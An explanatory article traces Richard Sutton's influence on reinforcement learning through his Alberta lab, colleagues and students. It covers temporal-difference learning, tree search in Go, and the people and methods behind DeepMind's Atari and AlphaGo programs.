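# Richard Sutton's influence through his students, collaborators and the Alberta reinforcement learning community

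## Sutton's main ideas and the Alberta research group

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, and one of the founders of reinforcement learning (RL), the study of how a machine can learn by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. He earned a degree in psychology at Stanford in 1978 and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1984, under Andrew Barto. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*, he worked at the telephone company GTE's laboratories from 1985 to 1994, returned to Massachusetts for three years, and spent 1998 to 2002 at AT&T Labs. In 1998 he and Barto published *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which is still the field's standard textbook. He moved to Alberta in August 2003. He and Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize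 in computing.

Part of Sutton's influence came through people who had spent time in Edmonton. Several of them joined DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought, and worked on its programs that played Atari video games and the board game Go. Some had been Sutton's students, while others had worked mainly with his colleagues in a department that was strong in games research before he came.

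### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the field's word for whatever chooses the actions) acts, receives a number called the reward, and has to work out which actions bring more reward without being shown the right answer. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the second edition of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the subject's two most important distinguishing features. Delay makes it hard to assign credit. A chess player who wins on move 60 may owe the win to move 20, but she can't tell that from the result alone. The agent also faces a dilemma that does not arise in learning from labelled examples. It should repeat what has worked to earn reward, but it has to try new actions to find out what works.

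Reinforcement learning is formalized as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, partly by chance. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Standard theory assumed that the agent knew all the odds and rewards in advance. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, credits Barto and Sutton with a framework that drops this assumption. ACM also names forerunners, including Alan Turing, who proposed teaching machines by reward and punishment in 1950, and Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program of the late 1950s learned by playing against itself.

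Much of reinforcement learning depends on the value function, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation. In a game where the only reward is 1 for a win, a position has a value of 0.70 if a player who keeps to the current policy would win from there 70 percent of the time. Good values let an agent judge a move by the position it leads to, long before the game ends, but they are hard to get.

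### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects a prediction by means of a later prediction, without waiting for the final outcome. ACM ranks it as Barto and Sutton's foremost contribution, and the 1988 paper that set out the method is Sutton's alone. Its simplest form fits on one line:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, and s′ is the state it has reached. V(s) and V(s′) are the current estimates of their values, and r is the reward for that step. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. The step size α (alpha) sets how much one experience changes the estimate. The arrow means that the new value replaces the old one. The expression in square brackets is the TD error, the difference between what the agent expected at s and what it expects one step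 later, including any reward from that step.

Suppose a game program rates its position at 0.50, an even chance of winning. After its move and the opponent's reply, it rates the new position at 0.70. No reward arrives in the middle of a game, so r = 0. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the TD error is 0 + 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The program adds a tenth of this error, 0.02, to its estimate for the earlier position, which rises to 0.52.

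A Monte Carlo method instead waits for the final result and uses it in place of r + γV(s′). In the same example, the estimate would go to 0.55 after a win or 0.45 after a loss, but only once the game was over. A single result is also noisy, since the program may have lost from a good position because of a mistake forty moves later. The figure of 0.70 draws on what the program has already learned about positions like s′, but it is still an estimate, so any error in it passes back to s. Researchers use the term bootstrapping for updating one estimate from another in this way.

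Sutton and Barto's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the difference between TD and Monte Carlo learning with a drive home. A driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. After 25 minutes, the driver is stuck in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25. The TD rule moves the first estimate from 30 towards 50 minutes while the driver is still on the highway, whereas the Monte Carlo rule changes it only after the driver gets home.

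If the estimates stay fixed during the trip, the Monte Carlo error is the sum of the TD errors along the way, each discounted according to how far ahead it occurs. On another of the chapter's drives, the driver leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes but needs 23. TD learning can use 5 minutes of this 8-minute error as soon as the car is behind a slow truck, and the other 3 by the time it turns into the home street.

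### Policy gradients

Values don't have to do all the work of choosing. Policy-gradient methods adjust the agent's rule for choosing actions directly, in the direction that raises expected reward. The policy becomes a formula with adjustable numbers, written θ (theta), that gives each available action a probability. If J(θ) is the reward to expect from acting on that formula, then the basic step is

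θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

where ∇J(θ), the gradient, is the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest. The agent cannot see this gradient and has to estimate it from experience. Roughly, it tries actions and makes the ones that turned out better than expected more likely. A learned value function can supply the "than expected", so many systems use both: one part chooses and another part evaluates the choices. ACM's announcement attributes policy-gradient methods to Barto and Sutton "jointly and with others", and the last two words matter for any account of who owes what to whom.

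### How the Alberta group grew

Edmonton had a machine-learning centre before Sutton arrived. Greiner (2002) announced the centre, AICML, that October in *Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning*. It would begin with bioinformatics and interactive entertainment, including computer games, and it was recruiting at every level up to endowed chairs. The department was already strong in games. Jonathan Schaeffer, who was on the faculty by then, led the team that solved checkers in 2007. AICML, now called Amii, includes that result in its history of reinforcement learning, though the proof relied on massive search, not learning from reward.

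Sutton told an interviewer in 2019 that he came to Alberta for a tenured post, for the people the university was hiring, and out of distaste for American politics after the invasion of Iraq. The provincial agency iCORE also granted him $600,000 (Canadian dollars throughout) a year for five years, and the university added about $540,000 a year, according to iCORE's *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Brown reported in *Rich Sutton honoured by world's oldest national scientific institution* that the province put $8.8 million towards his chair from 2003 to 2018.

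Sutton used this funding to found the Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence (RLAI) lab. The chair provided only part of the lab's income. In *iCORE Annual Report 2006*, Sutton (2006) put AICML's contribution for the year at about $800,000, more than the iCORE grant. iCORE had planned for a team of 18, but Sutton (2016) counted about four times as many in *AITF Annual Report 2016*, and the lab was still that size the following year (Sutton, 2017, *AITF Annual Report 2017*).

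| Year to March | Members | Graduate students | Papers in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 plan | 18 | 10 | – |
| 2006 | about 40 | 24 | 39 |
| 2016 | about 73 | 47 | 32 |
| 2017 | about 74 | 46 | 24 |

Michael Bowling, who arrived in Edmonton the same year, has credited this growth to both provincial funding and Sutton. In Business in Edmonton's *Edmonton's Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, he dated the critical moment to 2002, when the province began to fund basic research through AICML, and said that the number of AI and machine-learning faculty had nearly doubled since. Speaking to Brown, he stressed Sutton's fame and funding, saying "he spread it around to the colleagues around him." The two accounts are largely compatible, since the province had set up the centre before it recruited Sutton, its best-known researcher, and his arrival then made the centre much easier to build on.

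### Who worked on what

In Alberta, Sutton's own research was more about knowledge than about games. In the 2006 report, he said the lab's main question was how a machine can represent what it knows about the world in a form it can check and learn for itself. He proposed expressing knowledge as predictions about what the machine's sensors will register if it behaves in a certain way. Some of these predictions concerned options, which are courses of action lasting several steps that an agent can learn and choose as a unit. A later architecture, Horde, learned thousands of such predictions in parallel.

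Patrick Pilarski applied this research to medicine, and of the senior members, he applies Sutton's ideas most directly. He works on artificial limbs that adapt to their wearers. By 2016 the lab was using Horde to learn 18,000 predictions at once on an advanced prosthetic arm.

Bowling's best-known work is on poker, where players cannot see each other's cards, so a program has to reason about what its opponent knows. In 2015 he and his students essentially solved the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, meaning that a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell their program from a perfect player. The version without a betting limit has more than 10^160 decision points, compared with just under 10^14 for the simpler game, and it needed a new method. Their program DeepStack, which they published in 2017, works out its play for each situation as it comes up, looking ahead to a certain depth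 and then using a learned estimate of what a hand is worth. DeepStack played 44,852 games against 33 professionals. Eleven of them finished the 3,000 games requested, and DeepStack beat ten of those eleven by a statistically significant margin. The learned estimate resembles a value function, but the team trained it on examples from random poker situations, not by TD updates during play. Bowling also led the team that built the standard Atari test for learning programs.

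Csaba Szepesvári, a theorist, came to Alberta from the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in September 2006. Much of his work concerns bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs and theorists try to bound how much it loses while learning them. Dale Schuurmans, who was at Alberta before Sutton, works on machine learning more broadly, including optimization, probabilistic models, and applications such as diagnosing heart disease from electrical and sound signals. Martin Müller, a Go researcher, also arrived before Sutton. Sutton's reports list Müller as an "associated" faculty member, a looser tie than the others had.

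The 2016 report lists 32 journal and main conference entries, one of which appears twice. Szepesvári is an author of 15, Schuurmans of six and Sutton of three. Workshop papers and a preprint add three more for Sutton. These counts are a poor measure of influence because they leave out teaching, advice and the textbook, but they do show that much of RLAI's published work did not have Sutton as an author.

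An "RLAI alumnus" belonged to the lab but was not necessarily Sutton's student. In 2006 the lab had 13 doctoral students, and Sutton supervised or co-supervised three of them. One was David Silver, later the lead researcher on DeepMind's Go program, whom he co-supervised with Müller. The other ten worked under Schuurmans, some jointly with other professors. Sutton had a larger share of the master's students, seven of 11. In his 2017 report, Sutton calls Martha White, then about to join the faculty, a graduate of the RLAI programme and adds that Bowling and Schuurmans supervised her.

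Bowling told Brown that he was never formally Sutton's student but that Sutton had "greatly shaped" what he works on and how he thinks about science. The lab also reached people who never came to Edmonton through RL-Glue, software its students built that let researchers connect any learning program to any test problem. Researchers from more than 30 countries used it for a benchmarking event in December 2005.

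### From AICML to Amii

According to Amii's *Origin Story*, AICML took the name Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, in 2017 and became an independent not-for-profit. That March, the federal government committed $125 million over five years to AI research and training, concentrated in Edmonton, Montreal and the Toronto–Waterloo area. In his 2017 report, Sutton explained that the vast majority of the lab's graduates were leaving Canada for large technology companies, which prompted the funding. Five of Amii's eleven principal investigators at the time came from RLAI. In *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future* (Snyder and Hemmadi, 2023), Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, said the institute had grown from 11 fellows at its 2017 launch to 31 by January 2023.

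In July 2026 Alberta promised Amii another $50 million over five years. *Putting Alberta's AI advantage to work* (Government of Alberta, 2026) reports that the province had invested about $100 million in the institute since 2002, and that Amii had 71 fellows and holders of Canada CIFAR AI chairs, which are federally funded research posts. That count may cover a broader group than Linke's 31 did, so the growth rate between them is uncertain. The minister of technology cited Sutton's Turing Award as proof that the province's early investment had succeeded, but much of the new money is for applying AI. The technology and advanced education ministries are contributing $15 million each, and the other $20 million comes from the ministries for social services, primary health care and schools.

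## What published research shows: from Sutton's ideas to Atari and Go

DeepMind's researchers described their Atari and Go programs in enough detail to trace most of the parts to earlier work. Some parts come from Sutton, and others come from his colleagues in Edmonton, from researchers in France and Hungary who worked on search, and from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Neither program uses options, one of Sutton's best-known ideas.

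### Options

*Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced options, which are actions that last several steps, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. The three did this work at AT&T Labs and the University of Massachusetts, four years before Sutton moved to Edmonton.

An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, a robot that has to get around a building might have an option for leaving a room. The option can start anywhere in the room, steers towards the door from wherever the robot is, and stops in the doorway. If someone pushes the robot aside, it steers from its new position, because it is following a policy rather than a fixed list of movements.

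The TD rule needs only a small change to work with options. If an option takes k steps, collects a discounted reward R on the way and stops in state s′, the estimate for the starting state moves towards R + γ^k V(s′). Suppose the doorway is six steps away and has a value of 0.80, there is no reward on the way, and γ = 0.9. The estimate then moves towards 0.9^6 × 0.80, or about 0.43, so a single update carries information across six steps.

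AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searched and chose one move at a time. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) lists 62 references, none of them on options. The Atari program held each joystick action for several frames, but only as a fixed shortcut to save computation.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Go has more than 10^170 positions and up to 361 legal moves. Counting material gives a chess program a reasonable first estimate of who is ahead, but Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, call such measures "next to worthless" in Go. Programmers spent decades writing thousands of patterns by hand, but their programs played no better than a weak amateur.

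Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which the French researcher Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, evaluates positions by simulating games instead of using a handmade score. The program plays thousands of quick games against itself from the current position and builds a tree of the positions that occur early in those games. For each position in the tree, it records how many games reached it and how many of those it won. Each new game follows the most promising branch to the edge of the tree and adds one position there. The game then continues to the end with fast, partly random moves, a stage called a playout. The program uses the result to update the win rates of the positions along that branch.

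The difficulty is in deciding which branch is promising, since a good move may have lost its first few games by bad luck. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári dealt with this in 2006 by treating every position as a bandit problem. Their algorithm, UCT, picks the move a that maximizes

Q(s,a) + c√(log N(s) / N(s,a))

where Q(s,a) is the share of simulated games won after that move, N(s) counts the visits to the position, N(s,a) counts the times the program tried the move, and c sets how much it explores. Say one move has won 60 of 100 games and another 5 of 10. With c = 1, the first scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and the second 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries the second one next. With unlimited simulations, UCT converges on perfect play.

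Szepesvári did this work before he moved to Edmonton. Alberta gained a co-inventor of UCT, but the invention itself was Hungarian.

### Silver's thesis and temporal-difference search

Basic MCTS evaluates every position separately, so it learns nothing about a position from a nearly identical one, and it bases each estimate on noisy final results. Silver (2009) tried to fix both weaknesses with TD learning in his doctoral thesis at Alberta, *Reinforcement Learning and Simulation-Based Search in Computer Go*. He published the main results with his two supervisors in *Temporal-difference search in computer Go* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2012).

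Silver's program, RLGO, represented a position on the small 9×9 board with about a million binary features. Each feature was 1 if a particular arrangement of black stones, white stones and empty points appeared at a particular place on the board, and 0 otherwise. The arrangements ranged in size from a single point to a 3×3 square. RLGO gave each feature a weight, added up the weights of the features present, and converted the sum into a probability of winning. It learned the weights by playing games against itself (self-play), with a TD update after each move.

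This produced a competent player rated about 1,200 Elo. GnuGo, a conventional Go program, was rated 1,800, and a 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75 percent of games. Patterns as small as 3×3 don't generalize well across games of Go, since the same shape may be good in one game and useless in another.

Temporal-difference search gets around this by learning afresh from the current position. Before each move, the program plays thousands of simulated games from that position and applies the TD rule after every simulated move. A stone in the corner is usually worth little, but if it helps win from the current position, its weight soon rises. With 10,000 simulated games per move, a program using the same kind of features reached almost 1,700 Elo.

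Silver and colleagues compared TD search with plain UCT in tournaments of at least 200 games for each version. With the same number of simulations and no handwritten Go knowledge, TD search was clearly stronger. When both programs used the same handwritten rules for their playouts, TD search still did better, but the difference was not statistically significant beyond 2,000 simulations per move. Bootstrapping, the most distinctive part of TD learning, helped significantly.

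TD search took longer than UCT to run each simulation, however. With the handwritten rules, RLGO ran about 2,000 simulations a second, compared with UCT's 6,000. On a 15×15 board, TD search led by around 500 Elo when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, but the two methods were about level on the larger boards once the researchers allowed for TD search's lower speed.

Silver's fullest version kept one set of weights from earlier self-play and another that it relearned during the game. He called it Dyna-2, after Dyna, Sutton's 1990 design for agents that use the same rule to learn from real and simulated experience. With a conventional search added, it reached 2,130 Elo on a public server for Go programs. That was higher than any program from before the Monte Carlo era, including earlier reinforcement learning programs, which were rated about 1,850, but far below the best MCTS programs on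 the server, which exceeded 2,600.

Silver's work on RLGO is the clearest published case of Sutton's methods entering computer Go through Alberta. It also owed a good deal to Müller, who advised on Go and co-wrote the software library on which Silver built the program. However, tree search proved better than TD search for playing strong Go.

### MoGo

Silver's other route was to put TD learning inside a tree-search program. MoGo came from the University of South Paris, where Sylvain Gelly and Yizao Wang wrote it, and it was already the top-rated 9×9 program when Silver began to work on it with Gelly. In Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, the two reported how much each addition did for the program against GnuGo, at 3,000 simulations per move:

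| Version of MoGo's search | Games won |
|---|---|
| UCT with random playouts | 2% |
| With handwritten playout rules | 24% |
| With rapid action value estimation (RAVE) as well | 60% |
| With RLGO's TD-learned values as well | 69% |

RAVE evaluates a move using all the simulated games in which the program played it at any later point, not only those in which it came next. This gives a rough estimate very quickly. The idea goes back to a 1993 program by Bernd Brügmann.

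The TD-learned values gave the search a starting estimate for each position it had not yet visited. Their nine-point gain was real but not the largest, and a later test casts doubt on whether they had any special value. In that test, Silver and colleagues found that MoGo won 61 percent of its games against GnuGo with no starting estimate, 66 percent with handwritten knowledge and 68 percent with TD-learned values, each with a margin of error of two points. TD learning therefore roughly matched the experts' handwritten knowledge, and its main benefit is that nobody has to write that knowledge by hand.

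UCT played much worse when it chose playout moves with RLGO's values than with MoGo's handwritten rules, winning 9 percent of its games instead of 49 percent. (This test used 5,000 simulations per move and a weaker setting of GnuGo.) Yet by themselves, RLGO's values made a much stronger player than the handwritten rules did. Gelly and Silver concluded that even a playout policy that plays well can skew the simulated games towards unlikely outcomes.

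Gelly and Silver (2008) reported in *Achieving Master Level Play in 9 x 9 Computer Go* that, with RAVE and learned starting values, MoGo became the first program to reach human master level in competitive 9×9 Go. Silver wrote in his thesis that Gelly deserved most of the credit for making their combined method practical.

### AlphaGo, part by part

AlphaGo played on the full 19×19 board, and its training began with human games. Silver and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on about 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the next move. It was right 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best previous result from another group. The network was convolutional, which means it detected the same small patterns anywhere on the board. The researchers took this design from image recognition, where Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had used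 it with famous success in 2012. Sutskever also co-wrote the AlphaGo paper.

The team then copied this policy network and improved the copy by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and a policy-gradient update made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. After this training, it beat the original network in more than 80 percent of games. The update used REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992. The team cited Williams's work along with a 2000 paper on policy gradients by Sutton and three co-authors.

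The finished program used the network that imitated humans to guide its search. That network worked better there than the copy improved through self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves. AlphaGo used the self-play network only to produce games from which it could learn to evaluate positions.

Those values came from a separate value network, and the team did not train it by TD. For a position s from a game that ended with result z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the network's weights θ changed according to

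Δθ ∝ (z − v(s)) ∂v(s)/∂θ

AlphaGo's value network learned only from the final result of each game, z, which makes its training a Monte Carlo method. A TD update would have used the estimate for a later position in place of z. The network needed an enormous number of games. When the researchers trained it on whole human games, it memorized them, and its error on new games was about twice its error on the training games (0.37 against 0.19). They solved this by having the program play 30 million games against itself and taking a single position from each.

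AlphaGo therefore did not learn to judge positions with Sutton's best-known algorithm, temporal-difference (TD) learning, which would have been the most direct link between his work and the program. The Monte Carlo learning it used is one end of TD(λ), a family of methods that Sutton set out in 1988, in which λ controls how far an update relies on later estimates. But counting it as TD learning would stretch the term to cover any average of final results, so this connection means little. Silver and colleagues said only that AlphaGo's search, which averaged the value network's estimate of a position with the result of a playout, resembled TD(λ) "in some respects". They traced this use of values to earlier programs for backgammon and Scrabble, and contrasted it with the starting estimates in MoGo. AlphaGo did take from reinforcement learning the aim of learning a value function from self-play,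 along with the policy gradient method used to produce the games.

The search used MCTS. The policy network suggested moves to explore, and the other two components evaluated the resulting positions. The researchers measured each part's contribution by removing it and holding a tournament between the versions, on one machine with five seconds per move. On their rating scale, a 230-point lead means winning 79 percent of games.

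| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network (simple patterns instead) | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |

The strongest rival program, Coulom's Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929, so AlphaGo would have been well ahead of it with only tree search, playouts and a network that imitated humans. The value network added another 474 points, a big improvement, but removing it lowered the rating less than removing either the playouts or the imitation network. The team did not report a version with TD-trained values, so the tournament results don't show whether TD would have done better or worse.

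The complete program won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. They also played five informal games at a faster pace, of which the program lost two. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. It used a single network for both moves and values, and dropped the first AlphaGo's playouts and policy-gradient step. The network learned to predict both the moves its tree search preferred and the winner of each game, so its values still came from final results. AlphaGo Zero was closer than the first AlphaGo to Sutton's picture of an agent that learns from its own experience, but its algorithms were further from his work.

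### The Atari suite and DQN

The line from TD learning to DeepMind's Atari program is much more direct. It starts with a test suite from Michael Bowling's group. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, into reinforcement-learning problems with a common interface. The agent receives the screen image, chooses among 18 joystick actions and gets the change in score as its reward. Other people had designed the games for human players, so researchers could not tailor them to a favourite method. The group also proposed tuning an agent on a few games and then testing it on others it had never seen.

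They also supplied scores to beat. Their learning agents used Sarsa(λ), a TD method for learning the values of actions, with handmade descriptions of the screen. These agents did better than simple baselines, such as random play, in 40 of 55 games, but fell far short of what was possible. In *Asterix*, the best of them scored 987, while a UCT search that could run the game ahead before each move scored 290,700.

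DeepMind's first answer came in Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Silver was one of its seven authors. Their program, the deep Q-network or DQN, learned from the screen image with no handmade description. A convolutional network took in the last four frames and gave out a value for each action. The learning rule was Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989:

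Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The expression in brackets is a TD error that uses the value of the best next action as the value of the next state. DQN used the TD step that AlphaGo's value network left out, but in Watkins's version rather than Sutton's.

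The DQN team named TD-Gammon as a starting point. Gerald Tesauro wrote this backgammon program at IBM in the early 1990s, and it learned by TD and self-play with a small neural network. Attempts to repeat its success in other games had been disappointing, and theorists had shown that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, with its estimates growing instead of settling. In Edmonton, Sutton, Szepesvári, their student Hamid Maei and others had developed gradient-TD methods to address this problem, with proofs of convergence. Mnih and colleagues discussed those methods but did not adopt them, because nobody had yet extended them to the kind of problem DQN was built to solve.

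They instead used experience replay, an older idea of Long-Ji Lin's. DQN stored its last million steps and learned from random samples of them, which broke up the long runs of near-identical frames. The method came without a guarantee, but it worked, and Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance got much worse when the team switched replay off.

The 2013 program outperformed earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. The 2015 version in *Nature*, tested on 49 games, added a second, slowly updated copy of the network to keep the training targets stable. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts DQN above human level in 29 of the 49, with "human level" defined as 75 percent of a professional tester's score. The use of the same design and settings for every game impressed researchers more than any single score.

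*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes DQN's success to TD learning inside a deep network, with added mechanisms to keep the training stable. Bowling's group examined how much the deep network contributed. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) built some of the network's assumptions into simple linear features, for example that an object matters in the same way wherever it is on the screen. Their agent performed about as well as DQN. The deep network's advantage over the older Alberta agents therefore came partly from assumptions that people could also build in by hand, although DQN didn't require that work.

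The suite may be Alberta's most widely used contribution to this line of research. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that, as the suite became popular, researchers had come to evaluate their agents in very different ways, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Bowling and his co-authors created the suite. Sutton was not among them, although their learning agents used methods from his textbook.

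### What citations can prove

Sutton is an author of four of the 62 references in the AlphaGo paper: the textbook, the 1988 TD paper, the 2000 policy-gradient paper and the article on TD search. Müller is an author of five. Researchers cite some work because they used it and other work as part of the problem's history, so the counts don't show that Müller mattered more. Silver and colleagues cited the policy-gradient paper for a step in their own training and the 1988 paper for what earlier game programs had done.

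Shared methods are firmer evidence, because whether a program learns from TD errors is a matter of fact, but they are much weaker evidence of who passed the method on. When DeepMind started in 2010, TD learning and Q-learning had been in Sutton and Barto's textbook for twelve years, and Tesauro had made TD famous well before Sutton moved to Edmonton. Someone who had never met anyone from the Alberta group could have taken DQN's learning rule from the book. That would still be Sutton's influence, but through his textbook rather than his students.

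The best published evidence that Sutton influenced AlphaGo through personal contact is the article on TD search, which he and Müller wrote with Silver, later AlphaGo's lead researcher. Together with the MoGo papers, it shows that Silver was already working in Alberta on AlphaGo's central problem, how to combine learned values with search. It does not show that Sutton gave him the solution. Silver's team eventually found one that relied on deep networks and final game results, whereas the Alberta work had used linear features and TD. A supervisor may also shape which problems a student thinks are worth ten years of effort. Such influence rarely appears in a reference list, so the lack of a citation is weak evidence against it.

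## What careers and recollections show: the path from Alberta to DeepMind

Records of supervision and employment can show influence that citations miss, but even the list of Sutton's doctoral students is uncertain. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Richard Stuart Sutton*, an entry in a public database of doctoral supervision, lists three students: Doina Precup (Massachusetts, 2000), David Silver (Alberta, 2009) and Rupam Mahmood (Alberta, 2017). Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025) puts the number at more than a dozen.

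Amii's figure is much more likely to be right. The database relies on people sending in names. It omits Hamid Maei, who worked on gradient-TD methods, and Adam White, who finished his doctorate in the year to March 2016 and whom Amii names as Sutton's student. It also omits Khurram Javed, whom Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces as a former student of Sutton's at Alberta. It lists no students for Silver, although he is a professor at University College London (UCL), where he co-supervised Arthur Guez, one of AlphaGo's authors.

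A longer list would still require some judgement, because supervisors often share students, as Sutton and Martin Müller did with Silver. McGill University has listed 16 doctoral students in Precup's group, all with a second supervisor. Amii includes its chief executive, Cam Linke, among those who "studied under" Sutton, a phrase that need not mean a doctorate.

Precup, a student of Sutton's, finished her doctorate before he moved to Edmonton and then became a professor at McGill, in Montreal. According to the McGill Reporter's *Doina Precup to head DeepMind's new AI lab*, DeepMind chose her in 2017 to run its second Canadian lab, which opened three months after the one in Edmonton. The Gairdner Foundation's *Doina Precup* lists her as research director at Google DeepMind, a post she combines with her work at McGill and at Mila, Montreal's AI institute. A count of Alberta alumni at DeepMind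 would leave her out, although she holds one of the most senior posts there among Sutton's former students.

### Alberta's authors on the Atari and Go papers

In his 2016 annual report, Sutton wrote that four RLAI alumni co-wrote DeepMind's 2015 Atari paper, including two of its three main authors, Volodymyr Mnih and Silver. He added that the AlphaGo paper's two main authors, Silver and Aja Huang, had trained at the University of Alberta.

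The author lists support his account. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) has 19 authors, and the AlphaGo paper (Silver and colleagues) has 20. Six people who had studied or held research posts at Alberta co-wrote one or both papers.

| Name | Role in Alberta | Supervisor there | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Silver | Doctoral student | Sutton and Müller | Atari and AlphaGo |
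| Volodymyr Mnih | Master's student | Szepesvári | Atari |
| Marc Bellemare | Doctoral student | Bowling | Atari |
| Joel Veness | Postdoctoral fellow | Bowling | Atari |
| Aja Huang | Postdoctoral fellow | Müller | AlphaGo |
| Marc Lanctot | Doctoral student | Bowling | AlphaGo |

That makes four of the 19 Atari authors and three of the 20 AlphaGo authors. Sutton formally supervised only one of these six people, Silver, while Michael Bowling supervised three, so it would be wrong to call the group "Sutton's students". Silver was a main author of both papers, however, so his role was larger than a head count suggests.

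"Trained at Alberta" also only loosely describes some of them. Huang arrived with a doctorate from Taiwan, where he had already worked on tree search in Go. Mnih left after his master's degree for a doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. There he trained neural networks to interpret aerial photographs. DQN combined reinforcement learning with this kind of network, so Toronto can be credited with preparing Mnih at least as much as Alberta can.

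The link is easier to follow for Bellemare and Veness. They helped Bowling build the Atari test suite and later joined the DeepMind team that made it famous. However, neither co-wrote the first DQN paper in 2013, so DeepMind had published results on the suite before they appeared as co-authors.

### Where AlphaGo began

The University of Alberta has sometimes overstated its role in AlphaGo. MacPherson (2025), writing for the university in *AI's architect*, said that Silver developed AlphaGo "alongside Sutton and Martin Müller", but neither professor is among the AlphaGo paper's 20 authors. They worked with Silver on the earlier program RLGO and the search methods that grew out of it. In a 2017 article on DeepMind's new Edmonton office, the university also wrongly described AlphaGo as a program that Silver started during his doctorate.

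Silver gave his own account in *David Silver*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview published in 2020. AlphaGo began at DeepMind, he said, as a scientific investigation by himself, Huang and an intern, Chris Maddison. Deep networks had succeeded with images, and the three wanted to know whether one could judge from a Go board which move to play or who was winning. They bet on whether a network without search could beat a dan-level player, meaning a strong amateur, and it beat one who had joined the team. Silver then felt that reaching the top level of play was inevitable, and he and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, decided to expand the project.

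The university's mistake may come from a remark in the same 2017 article. Silver called AlphaGo "the culmination of 12 years of research that I began back in Alberta", which is true of the research but not of the program. The experiment that persuaded him to go ahead tested deep learning, whereas his Alberta work had used no neural networks.

### DeepMind's ties to Edmonton

Sutton's connection with DeepMind goes back to the company's first year. When DeepMind opened its Edmonton office in 2017, it called him its "first ever advisor from back in 2010". Hassabis told the university that he had met Sutton when DeepMind was a handful of people with a big idea, and that Sutton "encouraged us from day one". Both statements come from Hassabis, since the company's announcement is written in his voice. He is well placed to know who advised him, but he doesn't say in either statement what Sutton advised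 or whether the founders changed anything because of it.

The later ties are better documented. DeepMind gave RLAI $250,000 in 2015, which Sutton's report lists under joint research with Silver. The company was also one of four outside donors to a reinforcement learning conference that the lab hosted in Edmonton that June. Joseph Modayil, a research associate in the lab, moved to DeepMind in London. By 2017, according to the company, nearly a dozen Alberta graduates worked there. The gift and the conference came after the Atari paper, so they can't help explain how DeepMind came to do that work, but they show that the company thought the lab worth supporting once DeepMind had succeeded.

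DeepMind Alberta was the company's first research office outside Britain. Sutton, Bowling and Patrick Pilarski led it and kept their professorships. Adam White returned from the United States to join them. The other six researchers had worked on DeepStack, Bowling's poker project, so seven of the initial ten, counting Bowling, came from that project. Hassabis nevertheless explained the choice of city by saying that Sutton was based there, which suggests that Sutton was the main attraction.

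The office lasted less than six years. In January 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, decided to close it during a round of about 12,000 job cuts. According to an internal memo cited in Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office* (2023), researchers and engineers could move to other offices, while people in support roles would lose their jobs. Google did not confirm how many people worked in Edmonton. Linke, whose institute was in the same building, guessed fewer than 100.

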